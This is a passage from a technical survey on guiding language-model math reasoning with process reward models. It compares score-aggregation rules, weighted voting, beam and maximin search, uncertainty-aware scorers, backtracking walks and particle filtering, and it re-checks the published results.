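| Last step | 72.7% | – | 0.48 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Average | 72.1% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.41 | 0.46 |
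| Maximum | 68.8% | below 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 67.6% | below 0.001 | 0.09 |

The first four rules perform too similarly to rank. The sum fails because every extra step adds to it, and the maximum fails because one good step outweighs any number of bad ones. The minimum has the highest correlation on 14 of the 23 sets but not the highest accuracy.

Cinquin and colleagues note that their result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' preference for the product. The conflict is sharper on the six sets that appear in both main comparisons, where the last score leads the product by 0.9 points in the later study and trails it by 1.7 in the earlier one. Both studies used the same PRM, the same policy and eight samples per problem. The difference presumably came from the sampled solutions or details of the scoring, so a lead of a point or two in one study is weak evidence that either method is generally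 better.

Later work adds more scoring rules but doesn't settle which to use. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the average slightly better than the minimum but kept the minimum as its default, reasoning that a single error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers problems with images, uses the geometric mean. Its alternatives include a "streak score" that gives growing rewards for consecutive correct steps and subtracts a fixed amount for each wrong one, so the score depends on where errors occur but not on how severe they are.

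### Votes weighted by scores

A weighted vote adds up the path scores of all the solutions that share a final answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* includes a problem about a robot that travels a kilometer in 2.5 hours and a hallway in 90 seconds. The correct answer for the hallway's length is 10 meters. Among the sampled solutions, 139 end in 36 and 99 end in 10, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The path scores add up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so the weighted vote picks the correct one.

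Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but a weighted vote also depends on their size. If one ten-step solution scores 0.95 on every step and another scores 0.8, the first counts 1.2 times as much under the average or the geometric mean, and the result is close to a majority vote. Under the product, it counts 5.6 times as much (0.60 against 0.11) and can outweigh five lower-scored solutions. This larger difference in weight may be why the product did well in votes, but it also makes the vote more vulnerable to a solution that the PRM overrates.

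Weighted votes beat best-of-N in that study, whereas earlier work had found little difference. The suggested reason is over-optimization, since fairly weak reward models were scoring hard problems. *SCAN* (2025) compared the minimum score and the last score, each with and without voting, and also found that voting did better than picking the solution with the highest minimum score.

*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) combines the PRM's scores with information from the policy. With a PRM trained on PRM800K, its method averaged 61.7% across five policies, compared with 52.7% for best-of-N. This nine-point gain is much larger than the usual differences between using the minimum, product or last step score.

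Votes need final answers, so a search can use them only at the end, after all its pruning.

### Choosing among partial solutions

The choice of rule hardly matters in a greedy search. All the candidates in a round extend the same prefix, so they share every score but the newest, provided the PRM scores each step without seeing later ones. The product multiplies the newest score by the same number for every candidate, and the average adds the same amount to each. Both therefore rank the candidates exactly as latest-step scoring does.

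Scoring a path by its lowest step score differs from the other methods because it can produce ties. If the lowest score so far is 0.2, continuations that score 0.5 and 0.9 both leave it at 0.2, so the search can't use the PRM to choose between them. This is a particular risk with PRMs that forecast the final answer, because their early scores can be low. In the problem about daps and baps, the minimum stayed at the first step's 0.21 while the solution was being worked out.

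The two worked examples also turn out differently in a search. Suppose the beam width is one and each example's two solutions are the only candidates. The two solutions to the equation share their first step, and at the second step the wrong expansion of the bracket scores 0.15 against 0.85, so every rule discards it. In the other example, the correct path leads by 0.9 to 0.7 after the first step, so every rule discards the wrong path before the false alarm occurs. If the false alarm came at the first step instead, with the correct path scoring 0.2 and the wrong one 0.7, every rule would discard the correct path. Latest-step scoring could recover from that only if the beam were wide enough to keep both paths until the next step.

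With wider beams, the rules can rank candidates differently when they descend from different prefixes. Cinquin and colleagues tested two beam searches. The one that ranked prefixes by the newest score averaged 71.8%, and the one that used cumulative scores averaged 71.9%. The paper doesn't specify whether "cumulative" means the sum or the product. For prefixes of equal length, the sum gives the same ranking as the average, so the sum's bias toward long solutions mostly disappears.

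The two rules nearly tie overall but differ more on individual sets. The newest score did better on ten sets, the cumulative score did better on nine, and they tied on four. On AIME 2024, the search using the cumulative score solved nine of the 30 problems, and the search using the newest score solved five. On a multiple-choice set from Chinese university entrance exams, the newest score led by 71% to 64%. The prefixes in a beam often share most of their steps, which would make the two rules agree much of the time.

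Most other search experiments use one scoring rule throughout. Dalal and colleagues scored the latest step in their MR-BEN searches, which at least suited their PRM's Monte Carlo labels.

In their beam searches, Zhou and colleagues ranked prefixes by the minimum step score for the ordinary PRM, but by the latest step score for PQM and CRM. Only the ordinary PRM's accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B nearly halved between 4 and 100 samples. That PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, which should suit the latest score better. Ties in the minimum score may also have left much of the search unguided, so part of the drop could come from the ranking rule rather than the scorer. Repeating the search with latest-step scoring would show how much.

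Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, also compared rules for scoring partial solutions. Their search randomly chooses which prefixes to continue, with better odds for those that score higher. Besides the product, the minimum and the latest step's score, they tried giving the PRM the whole partial solution as a single block and using the one score it returns. They report that this method, which they call "model-based aggregation", was more robust and worked better. The PRM can then weight the steps relative to each other, which none of the fixed formulas can do. But they tested it in a search with random selection, and the results may differ in a beam search that keeps only the top-scoring prefixes.

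Saved candidate pools would allow a more direct comparison of the rules. An experimenter could complete each candidate several times to find the viable ones, as Yu and colleagues did, then apply every rule to the same step scores and count how often it keeps a viable prefix. The experimenter would still need to run full searches afterwards, because each rule changes which candidates appear in the next round.

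## Keeping a varied set of partial solutions: maximin search

All the aggregation rules compared so far score each prefix separately. If the PRM overrates a particular mistake, every prefix containing it ranks higher, and these prefixes can fill the beam. In August 2026, Joo and Klabjan proposed *maximin search*, which chooses the surviving prefixes as a set, accepting somewhat lower scores for more variety. They also derived a lower bound on how often ordinary selection goes wrong.

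### A lower bound on losing the viable path

The bound uses the same kind of noise as the MR-BEN analysis, normally distributed and independent for each prefix. Greedy search is certain to pick a non-viable prefix if every viable prefix scores below some cutoff and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. With v viable and u non-viable prefixes in the pool, the chance of this is at least

Φ(a)^v × [1 − Φ(a + g)^u]

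Φ(*a*) is the probability that a normal random variable is less than *a* standard deviations above its mean. The cutoff is *a* noise standard deviations above the noise-free score of the best viable prefix. The gap *g* is the largest amount by which any viable prefix's noise-free score exceeds that of any non-viable prefix, measured in noise standard deviations. The formula holds for every *a*, so the most informative *a* is the one that gives the highest value.

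A weak policy makes both factors larger because it produces fewer viable prefixes and more non-viable ones. In a pool of 16 with g = 1, the best cutoff gives about 25% × 17% = 4% if eight prefixes are viable, and about 45% × 66% = 30% if only two are.

A beam of width w loses every viable prefix only if at least w non-viable prefixes score above the cutoff while all the viable ones stay below it. The table compares the bound with the actual risk when all viable prefixes have the same true score, one noise standard deviation above that of all the others.

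| Viable prefixes in a pool of 16 | Width 1, bound | Width 1, actual | Width 4, bound | Width 4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 56% | 7% | 16% |

The bound can be much further from the actual risk than this, because g compares the best viable prefix with the worst non-viable one. Adding one hopeless prefix to the pool raises g and lowers the bound, but the close competitors are still as likely to displace a viable prefix.

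Joo and Klabjan then average over the pools a policy would produce if each continuation stayed viable with probability p. This adds a second kind of failure, a pool with no viable prefix, which has probability (1 − p)^N for N candidates. Suppose p is 10% and the gap is again one standard deviation. Going from 4 candidates to 16 cuts the share of pools without a viable prefix from 66% to 19% but raises the share with a wrong selection from 14% to 48%. Total failures still drop from 80% to 66%, so the search can improve even as selection errors become much more common.

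### Small risks over many steps

If each step has a 5% risk of losing the last viable prefix, 36% of searches still have one after 20 steps (0.95²⁰). At a 1% risk per step, 82% do. The steps don't need to be independent, as long as the risk at each step is the risk for searches that still have a viable prefix.

The theorem shows only that the risk accumulates, whereas according to the paper's abstract, non-viable prefixes become more likely to get spuriously high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. In the model, the noise never grows from one step to the next, so if the pools are similar, later selections are at least as safe as early ones.

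The calculation also assumes that a search never recovers a path it has lost, which follows from the formal definition of viability. Taken literally, though, that definition makes almost every prefix viable, because some continuation corrects the mistake. To apply the result to real searches, "viable" has to mean that the policy succeeds from the prefix reasonably often. A search can then sometimes recover, so the 36% is no longer a strict limit.

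The bound describes only guided search, so it also can't show whether guided search does worse than a single sample or best-of-16. Suppose 90% of the policy's steps keep a solution viable. A single sample then stays viable through 20 steps 12% of the time, compared with 36% for a search that loses the viable path at 5% of steps. Sixteen independent samples would include at least one correct solution 87% of the time, but best-of-16 would still have to recognize it.

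### Charging for similarity

To handle errors that several prefixes share, Joo and Klabjan assume that prefixes with similar content have similar scoring errors. Their selection then works as follows:

1. The PRM scores every prefix in the pool. Its internal activations at the end of the prefix serve as a numerical summary of the content.
2. The program compares these summaries and gives each pair of prefixes a similarity between 0 and 1.
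3. The value of a set of survivors is the sum of their scores minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight multiplied by √(sum of similarities), where the sum counts each pair twice and each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1, once.
4. The search keeps the set with the highest value and extends it as usual.

If the scoring errors vary as smoothly as assumed and the weight correctly limits their size, the penalty is the most by which the PRM could have overrated the set's total. The search therefore picks the set with the highest worst-case total, which is why it is called "maximin". The penalty is w times the weight for w identical prefixes, but only √w times the weight for w completely different ones.

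Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The answer is 60. The pool contains four first steps, and the beam holds two.

| Prefix | First step | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| A | There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, so 70 numbers qualify | 0.90 |
| B | Adding the 20 multiples of 5 to the 50 even numbers gives 70 | 0.88 |
| C | A number fails to qualify only if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 0.80 |
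| D | The numbers that qualify are the multiples of 10 | 0.60 |

A and B both mistakenly count the multiples of 10 twice. Suppose their similarity is 0.95, the similarity of every other pair is 0.10, and the weight is 0.3.

| Survivors | Total score | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.78 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| A and C | 1.70 | 0.44 | **1.26** |
| B and C | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| A and D | 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
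| B and D | 1.48 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| C and D | 1.40 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and B and discards C, the only viable prefix. Maximin search keeps A and C. But if C had scored below about 0.73, maximin search would also have discarded it and kept A and B.

The penalty doesn't depend on whether a prefix is correct. If A and B were two wordings of a correct step and C a new mistake, the search would keep C given the same numbers. That would usually be a small loss, since one correct version would survive. With a beam width of one, the penalty is the same for every prefix, so the method becomes ordinary greedy search.

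Choosing the weight is difficult because nobody knows how large the PRM's errors are during a search. Joo and Klabjan estimate their size from the largest change in step scores within a path, assuming that a PRM whose scores vary sharply is less reliable. This is a rough guide, because a PRM that consistently overrates a mistake can give it steady scores.

Checking every possible set is feasible for 4 survivors out of 16 (1,820 sets) but not for 16 out of 64 (about 490 trillion). The program therefore builds a set one prefix at a time, then swaps prefixes in and out as long as the value improves. With 16 candidates, this adds 0.27% to the running time.

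### How alike are the candidates?

The method can help only if beams fill up with similar prefixes. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in reward-guided beam search with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. They sampled several continuations from each prefix and compared them using a separate text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

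That figure alone is weak evidence, because any two solutions to the same word problem share most of their vocabulary. More convincingly, prefixes with more similar continuations also led to fewer distinct final answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 on average.

Huang and colleagues save computation when candidates are similar by keeping fewer of them and generating fewer continuations from each. In PRM-guided beam search with Llama, this cut the number of tokens by 10% to 22%, but accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.0% on GSM8K and from 59.3% to 58.0% on MATH. Maximin search instead replaces near-copies with other prefixes.

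A simpler way to keep variety is to divide the beam into separate groups at the start and rank prefixes only within their own group. An overrated mistake in one group then can't displace a correct path in another. According to *ETS* (2025), this method, called Diverse Verifier Tree Search, is more accurate than standard beam search at larger widths. It doesn't measure similarity, so two groups can still contain the same approach.

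### Results on four test sets

Joo and Klabjan tested two small policies, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork. They ranked prefixes by the average of their step scores. They generated four continuations of each surviving prefix, so a pool of 16 had 4 survivors and a pool of 64 had 16. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs for AIME.

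| Policy and test set | Best-of-16 | Plain beam, 16 | Maximin, 16 | Best-of-64 | Plain beam, 64 | Maximin, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
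| Phi, MATH | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi, AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

The paper reports average improvements of 17% to 35% over plain PRM-guided beam search, but the table doesn't support that range. With 16 candidates, the relative gains averaged over the four test sets are 28% for Qwen and 26% for Phi. With 64 candidates, they are 3% for Qwen and 9% for Phi. The overall average is 17%.

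Even this average overstates the improvement, because most of it comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. Phi's improvement from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a 102% gain but amounts to 1.3 more problems solved per run. On GSM8K and MATH alone, the average relative gain is 2.5%, or 1.9 percentage points. Maximin search also beat best-of-N on those two sets by an average of 1.6 points.

Some AIME 2024 figures in the paper's text also differ from the table. For Phi with 64 candidates, the increase is from 6.7% to 13.3% in the text but from 7.8% to 8.9% in the table. For Qwen with 16 candidates, plain beam search scores 10.0% in the text and 8.9% in the table. The figures in the text all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, so they may come from an earlier version with a single run.

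Maximin search scores higher than plain beam search in seven of the eight comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, though the gains are modest. The largest gain, with Qwen on MATH, is 22 more problems solved out of 500.

Averaging the step scores may have worsened the lack of variety that maximin search corrects. In a ten-step prefix, nine of the ten averaged scores come from steps it shares with its siblings. The four continuations of a highly rated prefix therefore tend to have similar scores and can take all four places. If only the latest step's score counted, a single low score would separate them more. Repeating the comparison with latest-step scoring would show how much of the gain depends on averaging.

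### The added-noise test

Joo and Klabjan tested how a worse scorer affects the two searches by adding independent random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems, with Qwen as the policy. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, plain beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. At a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%.

The starting points are unclear. The paper first gives accuracies without noise of 76% for plain beam search and 79% for maximin search, but later says that a little noise improved plain beam search "from 71% to 73%". With 100 problems, every loss must be a whole number of problems. The reported percentages fit starting points of 71 and 74, and don't fit 76 and 79:

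| Standard deviation of added noise | Plain beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 74 |
| 1 | 62 | 73 |
| 3 | 59 | 70 |

Maximin search still holds up better, so the conclusion stands. But if the same search can score 71 in one run and 76 in another, a three-point lead on these problems is weak evidence of a real difference. The same caution applies to the paper's other tests on this subset, such as the drop from 79% to 77% when the program skips the swapping stage.

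The test also uses independent noise, whereas the similarity penalty is meant for errors that similar prefixes share. Maximin search may instead have done well because the program increases the penalty weight when added noise makes step scores fluctuate, so it relies less on the scores and more on variety. A more direct test would raise the scores of all prefixes that use one particular wrong method and count how often a viable prefix survives.

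### Scorers that report their own uncertainty

Maximin search infers the PRM's reliability from outside the model, but a PRM can also learn to estimate its own reliability. If a step's true success rate is 50%, 16 completions from that step will often produce 6 or 10 correct answers instead of 8. Ordinary training on soft labels treats the resulting label of 0.375 or 0.625 as exact.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BetaPRM, a PRM trained on the counts themselves. It predicts a chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the prediction is more certain. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so a score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99.

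BetaPRM was tested on mathematics problems with images, using best-of-16 and a penalty for solutions with many uncertain steps. Across four base models, its average score was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. A version that stopped sampling once one solution was clearly ahead used up to 34% fewer tokens, with slightly higher accuracy. BetaPRM was not tested in a beam search.

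A later comparison by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, found a smaller benefit. Averaged over four image-based test sets, best-of-16 reached 55.7% with BetaPRM and 55.0% with an ordinary PRM. BetaPRM's scores were also further from the true success rates, with an average squared error of 0.225, compared with 0.209 for the ordinary PRM.

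The paper's own model, BayesianPRM, reached 56.5% with an error of 0.173. It combines several scoring heads on one language model, gives more weight to the heads it expects to be reliable for the current prefix, and then favors the lower scores. The last adjustment is meant to correct for the fact that a PRM trained on a strong model's completions overestimates a weaker model's chances. This overestimation affects a search only if it differs between candidates.

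When choosing a final answer, it makes sense to prefer a solution with a reliable score. During the search, a partial solution with an uncertain score may still be worth keeping, since later steps can show whether it was any good. *Every Rollout Counts* (2025) derives how to divide a fixed number of continuations among partial solutions. If the scores are fully reliable, the highest-scoring partial solution should get all the continuations, but with limited confidence the shares should rise roughly in line with the scores.

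Yu and colleagues tried several ways of using uncertainty in their OVM-guided beam search on GSM8K. Adding each prefix's uncertainty to its score as a bonus did worse than ignoring uncertainty. Their method of repeated random draws worked better. Applied to pools from an ordinary search, it reduced the number of selections that lost every viable prefix by 6% to 14%, with the largest reduction where viable prefixes were rarest. But they report that uncertainty estimates were ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where the OVM performed poorly, and they recommend improving the scorer first when it is weak.

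## Sampling and backtracking in place of keeping the top scores

Maximin search chooses which prefixes to keep more carefully than beam search, but it still discards the rest permanently. Two alternatives use scores to set probabilities. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, from October 2025, proposes a random walk that can delete a step and try another. Particle filtering copies high-scored prefixes more often but gives lower-scored ones a chance of being kept. Both methods protect against an isolated wrong score, but they help less when the PRM keeps overrating the same mistake.

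### Losing the best path when every score is exact

The October 2025 paper gives an example where beam search fails without any scoring error. Suppose a solution is a string of 20 binary digits, and the policy picks each digit at random. A string that starts with 0 earns one mark if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Any string that starts with 1 earns 1/512 of a mark. The score of a prefix is the exact average mark of the policy's completions.

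During the first ten digits, a prefix that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, and one that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512. Beam search therefore ranks every prefix that starts with 1 above every prefix that starts with 0. There are 512 prefixes that start with 1 at length ten, so a beam of width 512 or less keeps only these, and the search ends with 1/512 of a mark. With 40 digits, the beam would have to be wider than 524,288 to keep any prefix that starts with 0. A method that samples strings in proportion to their probability times their mark would get the full mark a third of the time.

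This is a different fault from reward inversion, because a more accurate scorer wouldn't help. The scores correctly give the average result when the policy finishes a path without search, but a search needs scores for the best result it can reach from that path. If the scores measured that, a beam of width one would be enough. Monte Carlo completions estimate the average, and the best result is much harder to estimate.

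The example depends on partial marks. If answers are either right or wrong, only viable prefixes have exact scores above zero, so beam search always keeps a viable prefix when the pool has one. It can still choose the worse of two viable prefixes. Suppose one opening step leaves a single hard step, which the policy gets right 20% of the time. Another leaves three easier steps, each with a 50% chance, so the policy alone would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Greedy search picks the first opening because its score is higher (0.20 versus 0.125). But with eight candidates per step and exact scores, the search would get past the hard step 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸) and past all three easier steps 99% of the time.

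He et al. use a search that ranks prefixes by the policy's own probabilities. They also construct a case in which a beam of width one discards the best path at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

### A walk that can step back

The paper's algorithm, called VGB, treats partial solutions as a tree. The problem is the root, and each prefix branches into its possible next steps. The program holds one prefix at a time and moves as follows:

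1. Each possible next step has a weight equal to the policy's probability of writing it times the score of the resulting prefix.
2. Stepping back, which deletes the latest step, has a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
3. With probability 1/2 the program stays where it is. Otherwise it picks one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

For a prefix s with score V(s), the chance that a move goes backwards is

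V(s) / [V(s) + Σ π(a|s) · V(s, a)]

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of writing step a next. If the scores are exact, the sum equals V(s), because a prefix's chance of success is the average over its next steps. The walk then goes forward and back equally often. If the current prefix is overrated and its continuations score lower, the walk tends to retreat. A prefix scored 0.8 whose continuations average 0.2 sends it back 80% of the time.

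In the earlier problem, a coat costs $48 after a 20% discount, and the PRM scored the mistaken opening step 0.82 and the correct one 0.79. Suppose the policy writes each step half the time. The mistaken step always leads to $57.60, and the correct one leads to $60 in 90% of cases and to an arithmetic slip in the rest. A program can check whether taking 20% off a finished answer gives $48, so $60 scores 1 and wrong answers score 0.

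| Position | Weight for stepping back | Weights for going forward | Chance of stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | – | 0.41 (mistaken step), 0.395 (correct step) | 0% |
| Mistaken step | 0.82 | 0 ($57.60) | 100% |
| Correct step | 0.79 | 0.90 ($60), 0 (slip) | 47% |

The walk may start with the mistaken step, as greedy search does, but it then has to backtrack. If it stops at the first finished solution and never pauses before then, it always returns $60, after 7.7 moves on average. Writing whole solutions until one passes the check would take only 4.4 steps on average, so backtracking doesn't help on a problem this short. It helps when solutions are so long that complete attempts almost never succeed.

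### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem assumes that finished solutions can be checked exactly and that every partial score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true chance of success. With ε = 1, a prefix that succeeds 40% of the time could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

For solutions of H steps, the walk then needs roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If it stops at a finished solution, that solution is almost a fair sample from the policy's own correct solutions. If it stops partway, the program runs it again, which brings the total to about H³ moves. The researchers note that a small change would reduce this to H².

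Errors in the partial scores slow the walk down but don't bias its final result. A finished solution has only one neighbor in the tree, the prefix one step shorter. In the long run, the time the walk spends at that solution depends only on the policy's probability of writing it and on the final check.

Sampling without backtracking lacks this protection. If two next steps are always equally good but the scorer overrates one by 20%, the sampler picks the overrated step about 55% of the time. Over a long solution, this bias compounds, and the mix of sampled solutions drifts far from an even one. All of these solutions could still be correct. Much of the theory is about preserving variety, which matters less to someone who wants one right answer.

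A serious reward inversion can make the guarantee useless. If the PRM gives 0.82 to a prefix from which the policy succeeds 1% of the time, the score is off by a factor of 82, and 82⁴ is about 45 million. If the policy never succeeds from that prefix, no finite factor is large enough. The mistaken coat step is one such case, and the walk handles it only because the next step exposes the error.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure scores this accurate either, because it usually makes squared errors small only on average over the policy's own solutions. The paper proves that small absolute errors are not enough. If the policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a scorer could give every early prefix a score of zero and be off by very little, yet offer no guidance.

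A second theorem requires the scores to be close only on average over the prefixes of correct solutions, and it needs no exact final check. However, the number of moves grows with H⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that most correct solutions do not become much rarer than they should be.

### Experiments with brackets and short texts

The main experiment used strings of round and square brackets that must close in the right order, with each symbol counting as one step. The researchers trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then asked it to complete a half-finished string of round brackets. They trained a scorer on 10,000 completions of that string and drew 3,000 new completions with each method.

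| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Sampling by score, no backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Greedy search, 32 candidates | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Backtracking was much more accurate than sampling without it, but greedy search with eight candidates was more accurate still. VGB produced more varied completions than greedy search. With 32 candidates instead of eight, greedy search was less accurate, and its correct completions were all identical. The version of VGB with momentum, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, needed far fewer steps, but in a further test it lost VGB's advantage in matching the mix of correct completions.

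The step counts flatter VGB, because each of its moves compares all eight possible symbols, whereas greedy search scores one sampled symbol per step.

The researchers also tested the methods with an exact final check on 12 such strings. VGB took 416 steps on average to produce a correct completion. Writing whole completions until one was correct took 604 steps and needs no scorer.

Another test used the kind of sequence that suits backtracking best, in which a bad choice is hard to recognize until the next position. Once the scorer had some training, VGB found correct sequences faster than sampling without backtracking, and its lead grew as the sequences got longer.

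When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote short Python tests, VGB came closer to the correct mix of test lengths, with an error of 70 against 92 (standard errors of 8 and 7). Two other measures showed no clear difference. None of the experiments used a mathematics PRM or a beam wider than one.

### Particle filtering

Puri and colleagues tested their random selection method, *particle filtering*, on mathematics with the Qwen PRM. It keeps N prefixes, called particles, and repeats three steps:

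1. The policy adds one step to each particle.
2. The PRM scores the results.
3. The program draws N particles with replacement, each with a probability proportional to exp(score).

Step 3 uses the softmax rule that Yu and colleagues tried on single selections, but applies it throughout a search. A high-scored prefix may appear several times in the next round, and some others disappear. If stored computation is reused, generating the text takes about as much computation as writing N independent solutions.

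Under this rule, prefixes with nearly equal scores are nearly equally likely to be drawn. Suppose four of eight particles contain the mistaken coat step (0.82) and four contain the correct one (0.79). A beam search that keeps the top four would lose every correct prefix. In particle filtering, each draw has a 50.7% chance of picking a mistaken prefix, so the chance that all eight draws pick one is only 0.4%.

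### How the particles can collapse onto one path

The odds compound if a wrong path keeps its advantage. A lead of 0.03 in every round makes the wrong path's expected share only 1.35 times as large after ten rounds. A lead of 0.3 makes it 20 times as large, and with eight particles the correct path has probably disappeared by then. Once the correct path is gone, neither particle filtering nor beam search can recover it.

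Chance alone also removes paths. Drawing eight times with replacement from eight equally scored prefixes leaves 5.3 different ones on average. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that even with a perfect PRM, the number of particles may have to grow at least as fast as √H for the results to follow the correct distribution.

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that, on 128 MATH problems, the PRM's scores for partial solutions of 1,000 tokens tended to be higher than the measured chance of success. This excess does harm only where it is larger for some prefixes than for others.

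The *effective sample size*, 1/Σwᵢ², measures how far a search has collapsed onto a few particles, where wᵢ is the probability of drawing particle i. With eight particles, it is 8 if all are equally likely and 1 if a single particle has all the probability. Searches with a higher effective sample size tended to solve more problems, but this is only a correlation. Harder problems might cause both a low effective sample size and failure.

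The remedy, *entropic particle filtering*, operates in the first half of the search. When the effective sample size drops to half of N or less, the program raises the softmax temperature so that more particles survive. As printed, the rule could never take effect with scores between 0 and 1, because the effective sample size would stay above 78% of N. The program presumably uses a wider scale. On a log-odds scale, for example, a particle scored 0.9 is 81 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.1, so a single overconfident score can cause a collapse.

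Two later methods address the same problem. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) replaces the PRM with the policy's own uncertainty. It adjusts the weights before variety runs out, because one brief drop in uncertainty could otherwise move every particle onto a flawed path. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) follows resampling with random revisions of the text, which restore some of the lost variety.

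### Results against beam search

Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with Diverse Verifier Tree Search, the variant that divides the beam into separate groups. These are the percentages of the 500 MATH problems solved with a budget of 64:

| Policy | Single answer | Weighted best-of-N | Divided beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
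| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering led by 7 to 9 points with the Llama policies and by about 2 points with the stronger Qwen policies. The comparison left out plain beam search, partly because Hugging Face had found that it performed worse than the divided version at budgets above 16.

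Giannone and colleagues did include plain beam search. Their MATH results cover 128 problems, and their AIME results are averaged over five runs and over budgets from 2 to 32.

| Policy and test set | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering | Entropic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 57.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 68.0 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
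| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 25.1 |

Ordinary particle filtering beat beam search in four of the six rows, and the entropic version beat it in five. On MATH, the two main methods differ by only three and five problems. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, particle filtering did better on all three sets, which is more persuasive than any single row.

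Giannone and colleagues also tried scoring one further step before each draw. With Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the entropic version from 25.0% to 25.6% on AIME 2024 and from 20.8% to 23.0% on AIME 2025. These gains are small and require generating an extra step for every particle. Snell and colleagues had found that looking ahead made beam search worse with the same amount of computation.

Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering and best-of-N 100 times on each MATH problem, with N = 32. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average doesn't come from large gains on a few problems outweighing losses on many.

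### What the randomness costs

Random selection lowers accuracy when the scorer is right. If a sound prefix scores 0.9 and a flawed one 0.3, beam search always ranks the sound one first, but a softmax draw between them picks the flawed one 35% of the time. Golowich and colleagues saw signs of this on ten MATH problems. Sharpening the PRM's scores, so that high-scored particles were selected more often, frequently raised accuracy, even though it moved the target distribution further from the correct one. They suggest that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones.

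Their theorem also guarantees little for searches of practical size. Suppose solutions have 20 steps, the PRM is perfect, and no next step is more than twice as likely among correct solutions as under the policy. The theorem then requires 80,000 particles to guarantee that the output distribution is within 10% of the correct one, but the experiments used at most 128.

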